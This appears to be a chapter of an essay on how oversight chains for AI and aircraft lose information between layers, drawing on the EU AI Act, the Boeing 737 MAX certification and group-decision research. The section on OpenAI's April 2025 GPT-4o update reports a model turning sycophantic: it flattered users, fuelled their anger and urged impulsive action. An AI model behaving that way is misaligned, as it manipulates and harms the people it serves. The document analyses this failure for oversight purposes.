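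A maker's test results can be accurate and still mislead a regulator. Suppose a bleed-detection tool catches 95% of ordinary bleeds and 60% of thin ones. If 5% of the bleeds in the maker's test are thin, the tool catches about 93% overall. If 30% are thin, it catches 84.5%. An official who can't read a scan could still ask how many of the bleeds were thin, but only after learning from someone that thin bleeds are harder to detect.

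Regulators can inspect the technology themselves, inspect how a company manages its risks, or rely on accredited third parties. Each approach requires different knowledge and tends to fail in a different way.

### Inspecting the technology

To test a system directly, a regulator needs staff who can choose revealing tests. It also needs correct answers from a source other than the company, to compare with the system's output. The main danger is that the staff don't understand the system well enough to know what to test.

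*Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliner designs. One test fires birds from a cannon into a running engine. The FAA wants the impact to be as damaging as possible, so engineers must agree which part of the engine is most vulnerable and what speed would harm it most. The FAA uses 200 knots, roughly an airliner's speed at take-off and landing. Critics prefer 250 knots, the speed limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replies that a faster bird would put less stress on the fan blades, but the Airline Pilots Association doubts this. Such judgements draw on engineering, materials science, statistics and ornithology, even though this is one of the simpler tests and covers only one component.

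Many of the people who can make these judgements work for the manufacturer. The FAA therefore appoints some of the manufacturer's engineers, usually with 15 to 20 years' experience, to check tests, calculations and designs on its behalf. The manufacturer pays them and usually nominates them, while the FAA trains and supervises them. Officially, they do routine work, and FAA staff design the tests and make the final decisions. But an internal review in 1989 found that the FAA had delegated almost all the certification of a new Boeing 747's flight management system. FAA staff did not know the system well enough to help set the test requirements or verify that it met the rules.

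Between 1980 and 1992, the number of these appointed engineers in the FAA's two main branches rose by 330%, while FAA certification staff grew by 31%. The ratio rose from about three appointed engineers per FAA employee to 11, and exceeded 30 in some of the most complex specialities.

Downer concludes that the FAA has replaced a technical problem with a social one. It assesses the people who build aircraft because it can't adequately assess the aircraft. Downer argues that more staff would not solve this, because the necessary knowledge comes from working closely with a technology and nobody can write all of it down as rules.

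To assess people well, a regulator must know their qualifications and record, what other specialists think of them, and whether they could delay a product without harming their careers. One engineer told Downer that peers are the best judges of who understands a system and who only sounds as if they do. The arrangement fails if the trusted engineers share a mistaken assumption or give in to pressure from their employer, a risk that drew wide attention after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

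Delegation did not obviously make aircraft dangerous in the period Downer describes. Of the 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991 whose cause investigators identified, only one in eight resulted from a failure of the aircraft's design or systems. But this is weak evidence that delegation works, since manufacturers have their own reasons to avoid crashes.

Downer's argument applies less strongly to a bleed-detection tool. The FAA can't destroy an unlimited number of expensive engines, but a medical device authority could run the tool on ten thousand scans fairly cheaply. It would be harder to obtain scans that the maker had never seen and that came with confirmed diagnoses. Testing a large language model is much closer to the FAA's problem, because the model accepts countless different inputs and may recognise a test.

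### Inspecting how a company manages risk

A regulator can instead examine how a company looks for risks and what it does about them. Officials could ask which product the company last delayed on safety grounds, who made the decision, and what evidence they used. This takes more knowledge of how organisations behave than of neural networks. Officials must be able to tell whether a procedure affects decisions or only produces documents.

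This approach fails when a company carefully manages the wrong risks. If nobody at the company has thought about thin bleeds, its records won't mention them, and an official who knows only about management won't notice the omission. Comparing companies can help the regulator catch it. If nine makers test their tools on thin bleeds and a tenth doesn't, the regulator can ask the tenth why, even without a radiologist on staff.

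Recent US state laws on developers of the most advanced AI mostly take this approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

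Officials learn from published frameworks which risks a company says it is managing, and from incident reports which failures it has noticed. New York's shorter reporting deadline gives officials earlier warning than California's, but probably with less explanation of the cause. Neither deadline helps with a failure that nobody at the company has detected. A whistleblower can contradict the company's account, but only about something an insider knows. The Illinois audits will add an outsider's findings, and officials who rely on them will need to know enough about auditing to recognise a superficial audit.

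*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider a company's overall accountability more important than having a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the system's decisions. The experiments on automation complacency give them good reason to doubt human review, since a person who approves many outputs in a row may check very few of them. But even if a senior manager is accountable, someone still has to notice when the system has failed.

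### Relying on accredited third parties

A regulator can also let specialist organisations assess products and concentrate on choosing and supervising them. In the European Union (EU) these organisations are called *notified bodies*, and they already assess many medical devices before companies can sell them. The regulator needs to know how to judge an assessor's competence and independence, ideally by repeating some of its assessments.

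The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 to add a list of codes for the kinds of system a notified body can assess. Some codes refer to types of product, and others to types of technology, such as AI that processes images, AI that generates content, and AI agents. The aim is for a body that assesses a bleed-detection tool to be competent in both medical devices and image-processing AI. The codes make gaps in expertise easier to see, but someone in government still has to judge whether a body has the expertise for the codes it applies for.

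When one third party tests many companies' products, a gap in its tests can leave the same weakness undetected in all of them. Suppose a notified body tests ten companies' tools on the same set of scans, which includes hardly any thin bleeds. All ten could pass even if they all tend to miss thin bleeds. A hospital that bought a second tool to catch the first one's errors might then gain little.

An assessor may also be lenient towards a company that pays its fees. The Omnibus partly addresses this for certain high-risk systems whose makers also developed the underlying *general-purpose AI model*, one that can perform many kinds of task. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the work if it does it badly. The company still pays the notified body directly but has less power to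 reward leniency with more work.

### What the AI Act requires of each layer

The AI Act combines all three approaches. It gives most duties to the *provider*, which develops an AI system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. For the bleed-detection tool, the provider is the maker and the deployer is the hospital. The most important duties for an oversight chain are in Articles 13, 14, 26, 70 and 74.

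| Who has the duty | Who it helps | What the Act requires for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Maker (Article 13) | Hospital | Instructions covering the tool's purpose, accuracy, maintenance and output, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that affect its accuracy |
| Maker (Article 14) | Operator | A design that enables overseers to understand the tool's relevant capacities and limitations, detect malfunctions, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override it and stop it |
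| Hospital (Article 26) | Operator, reviewer, regulator | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitoring; logs covering at least six months; reports of risks and serious incidents |
| National government (Article 70) | Regulator | Enough permanent staff with expertise in AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and the law |
| Maker (Article 74) | Regulator | Full access to documentation and to training, validation and test data where the regulator needs it; source code under stricter conditions |

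These articles require the maker to make it possible to understand the tool and the hospital to choose someone competent, but they don't require the radiologist to understand the tool. If a radiologist doesn't know the tool's weaknesses, a regulator therefore has to find out whether the maker left them out of the instructions or the hospital never passed them on.

Article 14 mostly concerns knowledge of how the tool behaves, such as what it can do, where it fails and what its output means. It doesn't require overseers to understand how the network works. This is sensible, given how little the apartment-price formula helped the people who saw it. But the maker can describe only the weaknesses it knows about or could foresee, and Article 13 requires it to report results for particular groups of people only "when appropriate".

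The five articles also don't require anyone to tell the radiologist what the reviewers check. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) makes the related criticism that the Act lacks provisions on organisational oversight. The minimum period for keeping logs could also cause trouble, because an auditor who visits once a year might find that the hospital has already deleted half of the year's logs.

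Article 14 requires a second human check for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, so either person can stop a wrong match. The article does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's verdict. National or EU law can also waive the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

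### Later deadlines and a weaker duty to train

Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes some uses in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council blame the delay on late technical standards and on national governments that were slow to set up authorities and assessment arrangements.

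Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore keep using an older bleed-detection tool that never has to meet the new requirements. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A separate rule on *AI literacy*, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly, has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and states that organisations need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The European Parliament and Council justify the change by citing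 the burden on organisations, especially small ones.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) expects organisations to comply by documenting their training and awareness programmes, without having to certify anyone's competence. The firm notes that Article 26 still sets more specific requirements for the overseers of high-risk systems. But that article won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028. Until then, the AI Act itself requires a hospital only to support its radiologists' AI literacy, although medical laws continue to apply.

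The practical loss may be small, since general training was never reliable protection. Doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when a language model gave them flawed advice. But the old wording let a regulator ask whether staff knew enough, while under the new wording a hospital may be able to satisfy the regulator by showing that it held a course.

### Awareness of automation bias

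The Act's treatment of automation bias has a similar weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that requiring makers to enable awareness of the bias does not adequately address its causes, which include the system's design and the context of its use. The maker controls the tool's screen, but queue length, interruptions and night staffing are up to the hospital.

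Experiments support the criticism. In one by Bahner and colleagues, experiencing an aid's failures during training reduced people's complacency but did not eliminate it, so a warning in the instructions is unlikely to eliminate it either. Corrêa and colleagues add that overseers may lack the time to judge an output properly or the knowledge to challenge it. For example, a radiologist who is fully aware of automation bias may still have too many scans to judge each output properly.

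Awareness is also hard to enforce. A regulator can easily check that the instructions contain a warning, but not whether a radiologist remembers it during a night shift. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both makers and deployers accountable. They also question whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness.

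Direct regulation would be better because it would give makers and hospitals a reason to change the conditions that cause automation bias. But regulators would need to understand experiments on how people use machines. Article 70's list of required expertise includes AI technologies, data protection and cybersecurity, but not psychology or the design of work, so an authority could meet every item without having anyone who can judge the quality of a study on automation bias.

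### Access to systems, and staff who can use it

The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to give national authorities access to the documentation and all the data used in development, where this is relevant and necessary to the authorities' work. An authority can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and other tests and checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

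For a bleed-detection tool, this order is reasonable. In the invented case where surgical drains misled a network, an official who looked through the training scans might notice that most of the drains appeared in patients with bleeds. The source code would probably not show this, because the network learned the association from the scans. But the official would have to recognise a drain or bring a radiologist who could.

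The Commission has broader powers over general-purpose models, which its AI Office supervises. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can first demand information from a company, with fines for incomplete or misleading answers. It can evaluate the model directly if that information is insufficient, or if a panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts for these evaluations.

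Under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), these evaluators' access can include the model's weights, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and prepare the model for them.

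Such powers are of little use without people who can exercise them, and many national authorities are at an early stage. In June 2026, the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reported that the choice of national authorities was clear in only nine of the 27 member states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. Austria, for example, had opened an AI service desk but had not yet appointed the authorities that would supervise the market and approve notified bodies.

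Article 70 requires a "sufficient number" of permanent expert staff but sets no minimum. Governments must review the authorities' needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the authorities have enough money and staff. The Omnibus also promises the AI Office adequate resources without giving a figure. Staff numbers alone would be a poor measure of adequacy. The FAA's certification staff grew by nearly a third in 12 years and still became more dependent on manufacturers' engineers.

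Outside experts can fill some gaps, but the people with the most practical knowledge of advanced models have often worked for the companies that build them. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with an AI provider, as well as contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Rejecting everyone with such ties might deprive it of the close knowledge that Downer considers essential, but ignoring the ties would give it the same conflict of interest as the FAA. The Commission could reduce the conflict by asking people with recent industry experience where a model is likely to fail, then having experts who are more independent run the tests and judge the results.

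## How information is lost between layers

A regulator that relies on other people's knowledge can act on a danger only if the information reaches its staff in a form they can use. Every other layer has the same problem. A *gap between layers* is a place where a failure gets through because of how the chain divides its work or passes on information, even though its members together could have caught it. This differs from a shared blind spot, where several layers examine the failure and all miss it.

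### Five kinds of gap

An *unassigned failure* is one that no layer is assigned to look for. For example, one hospital department might test the bleed-detection tool and another might test the software that orders the radiologists' worklist, but nobody tests whether that software pushes scans with missed bleeds to the bottom.

*Unshared knowledge* means one overseer knows about a problem but doesn't tell the overseer who could act on it. A radiologist might learn to distrust the tool on patients with surgical drains but never report this to the safety officer.

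An *unreadable message* reaches the right people, but they can't tell what it means. The tool's maker might announce that an update "recalibrates the decision threshold", and the safety officer might file the notice without realising that the tool will now flag fewer bleeds.

*Averaging* hides a bad result among many good ones. In the earlier example, the hospital's overall flag rate barely moved when a faulty update halved the rate on one model of scanner.

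An *assumed check* is one that each layer believes another has made. The hospital may trust the regulator's approval, which is based on the maker's tests, while the maker expects each hospital to test the tool on its own patients. This resembles diffusion of responsibility, but it can happen without anyone noticing a danger and leaving it to others.

Teaching people more about the technology helps most when they can't understand the messages they receive. It helps somewhat when averaging hides differences between cases, since someone has to know which cases to separate, but that person also needs the separate figures. It does little about a failure that nobody was assigned to look for, because people can overlook something they would easily recognise if they were looking for it.

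AI models can also leave out serious findings that fall outside their assigned task. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested four language models on 64 invented radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening finding. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the life-threatening one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported it in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. In another test, with 24 cases, a separate AI critic with an open-ended task restored every omitted finding. The models are old and the cases artificial, but the experiment is unusually good at separating the effect of the assigned task from the models' ability to spot the finding.

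Overseers need to know about the other layers so that they share what they know and don't wrongly assume that another layer has checked something. The radiologist has more reason to report the trouble with drains after learning that the safety officer sees only monthly totals. Banks (2026), in the opinion essay *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on relationships between colleagues, and that AI systems that seem certain may discourage professionals from consulting each other. The essay doesn't measure this effect, but if Banks is right, a tool could weaken the informal conversations through which people learn of its faults.

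### Groups discuss what everyone already knows

Information may still be lost when everyone meets in one room. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four university students to choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A was the strongest, with eight attractive attributes, four neutral and four unattractive. Candidates B and C each had four attractive attributes, eight neutral and four unattractive.

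In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, each member read all four of A's unattractive attributes but only two of the eight attractive ones, and each read a different two. Every member therefore had reason to doubt A, although the group together had enough information to see that A was best. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. The researchers had told all the students that their colleagues might have read different facts.

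Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion tended to strengthen the mistake. Where the information favoured B, support for B rose from 61% of members before discussion to 75% afterwards. Seven groups with divided information chose A, and each happened to include at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

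Probability explains part of this. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four will come up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to recall and argue for facts that support the candidate they already prefer.

Later experiments confirmed the pattern. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) found that three-person groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's (2012) meta-analysis of 65 studies found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than fully informed groups.

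Unlike a group of students, an oversight chain has job titles that show who is likely to know what, and a safety officer can ask the radiologist a direct question. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008) also points out that incomplete sharing does not always harm a group's performance. But a hospital's monthly review is likely to spend most of its time on the overall flag rate, which everyone has seen, and the one radiologist who has noticed the drains may not mention them.

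### Structural secrecy

Most members of a chain never meet, so their organisations decide much of what they hear about one another's work. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this affected a space shuttle launch in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed on a cold morning. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the booster had advised against launching. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument.

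Vaughan concluded that the engineers and managers who worked on the booster had come to accept damage to the seals as normal over several years. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. NASA's structure kept outsiders from seeing how weak the grounds for accepting the damage were, an effect she called *structural secrecy*. Specialists in one area could not easily judge the work of another. Reviews before each flight condensed the engineers' findings as they passed up the hierarchy. Safety staff depended on information from the people they were supposed to check.

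Information can be lost between layers even when nobody is keeping secrets. More paperwork may make the loss worse, because readers with too many documents fall back on the summaries. If a hospital responds to a missed bleed by sending its safety officer every log file, the officer might end up relying on the summaries too.

### What each layer knew about the Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly. Much of what follows comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff from company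 records and interviews.

Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines and mounted them further forward, which could make the nose pitch up too far in some manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a reading of the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this, but MCAS used only one at a time.

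MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA certified the aircraft a year later.

Boeing's engineers had asked about most of the dangers. In simulator tests in 2012, one pilot took about four seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", which in FAA usage implies multiple deaths and normally the loss of the aircraft. An engineer asked colleagues whether all pilots would recognise the problem quickly enough. In 2015 another asked whether the failure of a single sensor could mislead MCAS. When faulty readings came up again in June 2016, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately,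 but it did not do so in either crash.

Boeing's test pilots had direct experience of the redesigned software, and in June 2016 one found that MCAS kept undoing his stabiliser adjustments. Those at a review meeting agreed on a small fix, but decided that a faulty sensor did not require a redesign because other systems would also react to it. Boeing later told the committee that its experts and pilots had expected crews to manage the problem with familiar procedures. The chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a pilot had taken ten seconds to respond in the simulator.

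At least four *delegated reviewers* (Boeing employees acting for the FAA) also prepared, reviewed, approved or received documents recording the ten-second result. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In 2013, one of them had agreed to a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim. The minutes of the planning meeting include a warning that emphasising MCAS's novelty could mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing replies that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new.

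The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign of MCAS, but its key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not, according to findings by the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight manual. The committee could not establish whether he knew about the redesign. The FAA official who agreed to the request believed that MCAS was still as originally designed, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses covering MCAS, but delegated both approvals to Boeing in the last months before certification.

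Most airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had described it to Southwest Airlines in 2014, on two slides of a 75-page presentation. But the slides covered the original, weaker version, and the information did not reach Southwest's pilots.

### The gaps in the 737 MAX case

| Missing information | Who had it | Who lacked it | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS had become more powerful and worked at lower speeds | Boeing's programme leaders, FAA flight-test staff | Key FAA certification engineers, the official who approved the manual change | Unshared knowledge |
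| A slow response could be catastrophic | Boeing engineers, delegated reviewers | FAA, airlines, pilots, Boeing's chief project engineer | Unshared knowledge, averaging |
| MCAS existed | Boeing, FAA, at least one airline | Most pilots | Unshared knowledge |
| How MCAS interacted with other systems | Boeing's specialists, in part | Readers of Boeing's safety documents | Unreadable message |
| How pilots would cope with all the alarms that a failed sensor sets off | Nobody | Every layer | Unassigned failure |
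| Whether MCAS was safe with a faulty sensor | Nobody had established it | Every layer | Assumed check |

Averaging lost some of the information because Boeing's assessment used four seconds as the typical pilot response time. A typical figure can be accurate for most pilots and still hide the few who would lose the aircraft.

The FAA's draft review after the first 737 MAX crash concluded that an independent reader could not have understood the whole system from Boeing's safety assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel of aviation authorities, found that disconnected groups had received information about MCAS in fragments. According to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), the panel concluded that Boeing had withheld key information and that the FAA lacked the expertise to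 understand the system. More expertise would have addressed only the second problem, because a better engineer might have asked sharper questions but still could not have read a test result that the documents left out.

The alarms are a less clear-cut case, because federal rules did require an analysis of the warnings a crew would receive. But US accident investigators found that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests covered the combined effect of the alarms. As for the faulty sensor, the chief project engineer told the committee that the aircraft's certification had determined it to be safe, but the FAA had left much of that certification to Boeing.

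Vaughan's idea explains how two offices of the same agency could understand the same software differently. It doesn't explain the 2013 plan to play down MCAS, which was a deliberate choice. In August 2017, Boeing established that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft. Boeing then prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it, which Vaughan's idea doesn't easily explain either.

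Pilots needed to know little about the internal workings of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software. It would have helped them much more to know that MCAS could push the nose down, what might trigger it and how to stop it. Boeing sent airlines a description of MCAS in November 2018, but a 737 MAX still crashed in Ethiopia four months later. Someone still has to change a dangerous design, because telling people about it may come too late or not be enough.

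### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In the 737 MAX case, vital facts never reached the people who needed them. OpenAI's managers, by contrast, had heard a warning about an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, before they released it in April 2025. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

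OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks made on a model update before its launch. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Ratings and usage from a small number of users who tried the new version suggested that they liked it. Some company experts who had talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concern was mostly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and launched the update.

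Several kinds of gap contributed. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy and were researching related problems, but no test before release measured it, so sycophancy was an unassigned failure. Combined user ratings could also hide sycophancy, since people may enjoy flattery that harms some of them. The testers' warning was close to an unreadable message. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

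The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials overrule the experts. On this view, OpenAI had the experts' judgment but gave it too little weight. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* instead stresses that OpenAI released the update without testing for sycophancy, which would mean it lacked information it needed.

Both faults were real, and a calculation shows how they are connected. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious flaw of a kind the tests don't measure, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of those updates and 30% of the rest. When a tester feels uneasy, the chance of such a flaw rises from 5% to about 12%. If a week's delay is a tenth as bad as releasing a flawed update, the company should delay whenever the chance exceeds 10%. It should therefore delay this update and investigate, even though the update is probably fine.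 Good scores on the existing tests would hardly change this, because those tests don't measure the flaw.

How much weight the testers' unease deserves depends on their record, because the decision could be different if they were also uneasy about most good updates. A test for sycophancy would have made the judgement much easier by replacing a vague feeling with a measurement. OpenAI said it would add such tests and would block releases over concerns about behaviour even when the metrics were good. The second change matters more for the next unfamiliar problem, because no test for it will exist yet.

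### Does hindsight make the gaps look obvious?

People who know how a story ends tend to overestimate how easily others could have foreseen it. The House committee's staff had an estimated 600,000 pages of records to search, and they knew which questions about MCAS had turned out to matter. Boeing's engineers faced those questions among many others, most of which presumably led nowhere. The committee's staff call the errors "blatantly obvious", but they are judging with hindsight that nobody had in 2016.

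Two senior Republicans on the same committee were more lenient. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, they say that the FAA followed its certification process and based its decisions on assumptions that "we now know" need re-evaluation. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General agrees that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, but it found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Hindsight is therefore a weak defence of the process, which allowed this gap in the FAA's understanding, though it may excuse the individuals who followed it.

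A fairer test is whether a precaution would have seemed reasonable to someone who didn't know the outcome. Telling every FAA office involved that the MCAS software could now move the stabiliser four times as far would have passed easily, because it would have taken little effort and changes of that size are presumably rare. Boeing could also have recognised the weakness of relying on one sensor without a crash, since its earlier version of MCAS, built for a military tanker, used two. A rule that stopped work whenever an engineer asked a worrying question would fail, because it would stop almost every project.

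The testers' unease about GPT-4o falls somewhere in between. The AI newsletter Interconnects notes that models often seem odd during development, that it is hard to pin down what is wrong with them, and that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check. A company can measure how well its testers' unease predicts problems by having them write down before each release what worries them and how confident they are, then comparing these notes with what happens. The notes would have to cover the releases that went well, because a record made only after failures would have the same bias as an investigation.

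## Ways to divide knowledge among the layers

An organisation can prevent some of these gaps by deciding in advance who should learn what. This matters most when something changes, because some of what people know is then out of date.

Suppose a hospital replaces one of its CT scanners. The new machine makes 200 head scans a month, of which 20 show a bleed. On scans from the old machine, the bleed-detection tool missed three of every 20 bleeds, mostly thin ones along the tentorium, and wrongly flagged ten scans a month. On scans from the new machine, it misses six, mostly near the base of the skull, and wrongly flags 13. The tool still flags 27 scans a month in total, so a safety officer who watches only that number will see no change. The radiologists catch four of the six bleeds that the tool misses, and the other two patients go home undiagnosed.

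### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What it assumes | Main cost | Likeliest miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone learns the same core | A well-informed generalist would recognise most failures | Teaching everyone, and teaching them again after each change | A failure that the core leaves out |
| Each layer specialises | Some speciality covers every failure, and news reaches the right specialist | Communication between specialists | A failure that falls between specialities |
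| Each layer also learns the blind spots of the layers next to it | People know what their own layer tends to miss, and admit it | Regular contact between layers | A blind spot that nobody has noticed |
| Lower layers handle common cases and pass up exceptions | People recognise the cases they can't handle | Experts' time, and delay | A silent failure |

If every layer learns a common core, everyone might know that AI tools can get worse on a new scanner. But if nobody has the job of checking, nobody will have the figures for the particular scanner in use. If the core leaves scanners out, every layer will have the same gap in its knowledge.

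Under specialisation, the engineer who installs the scanner knows that it processes images differently but doesn't know that this could affect the tool. The safety officer knows the tool's record but may not hear about the scanner. The radiologists correct four of the tool's errors a month but don't consider them further.

If each layer knows its neighbours' blind spots, a radiologist who corrects two odd misses near the base of the skull will report them, knowing that they won't show up in the safety officer's totals. The officer knows that one radiologist sees too few bleeds to notice a pattern, and so compares the tool's flags with confirmed diagnoses for each scanner separately. This arrangement can still leave out people who aren't in the chain, such as the engineer.

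When the hospital relies on passing exceptions up, the radiologist on duty asks a senior colleague about doubtful scans. But the two undiagnosed patients' scans looked normal to the radiologist, who therefore didn't ask about them.

None of the experiments on operators and reviewers compared these arrangements directly. In this example, teaching each overseer what the neighbouring layers tend to miss achieves the most for the effort required, and a hospital can easily combine it with passing exceptions up to the next layer.

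### Why passing problems upward saves on learning

Passing exceptions up is common because it saves effort. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, Garicano (2000) showed that a hierarchy is a natural arrangement when it is hard to match each problem with someone who can solve it. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems, and specialists handle the rarer or harder ones.

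Suppose ten radiologists each see a rare abnormality twice a year, and learning to diagnose it takes 20 hours. Teaching all ten would take 200 hours. If one specialist learns it instead, and each of the 20 consultations takes 15 minutes of each person's time, the total for the first year is 30 hours.

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, use a simple version of Garicano's model with two layers. Problems range evenly in difficulty from 0 to 1. A worker with knowledge *x* solves every problem up to difficulty *x* and takes the rest to an expert, who can solve them all. Each consultation uses an amount *t* of the expert's time. A person's pay is *w* + ½*kx*², where *w* pays for time and *k* sets the price of knowledge. The average cost per problem is therefore:

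Cost = (*w* + ½*kx*²) + (*w* + ½*k*)(1 − *x*)*t*

The first part is the worker's pay, and the second is the cost of the expert's time. More knowledgeable workers cost more but ask fewer questions. The cost is lowest when:

*x* = (*k* + 2*w*)*t* / 2*k*

If *w* = 0.25, *k* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.5, the best level of knowledge is about 0.41, and each problem costs 0.51. Hiring only people who can solve everything would cost 0.65.

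### Problems that nobody passes up

These savings depend on workers recognising every problem that they can't solve. Xu and colleagues don't consider what happens otherwise, but a small change to their model shows it. Suppose workers recognise only a share *q* of the problems beyond them, and the rest produce nothing. If a solved problem is worth 1, the best level of knowledge becomes:

*x* = [(1 − *q*) + *q*(*w* + ½*k*)*t*] / *k*

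With the same numbers as before, *x* rises from 0.41 to 0.49 if workers recognise 90% of the problems beyond them, and to 0.83 if they recognise half. The experts in this model already know everything, so the organisation has to teach the workers, either to solve harder problems or to recognise them. Recognition often takes much less teaching. A radiologist can learn in a few minutes to distrust the tool's reading of the base of the skull on scans from the new machine, without learning why the tool fails there.

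An organisation can also escalate some cases that nobody doubts. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose this for submarine crews, who receive more cybersecurity alerts than they can read. Their system would choose which alerts to show an operator based on the risk involved and how busy the crew seems, judging by signs such as the submarine's depth and the number of nearby vessels. It would record every alert it handled alone and regularly have people review a sample of them. Conklin and colleagues have not yet tested the design.

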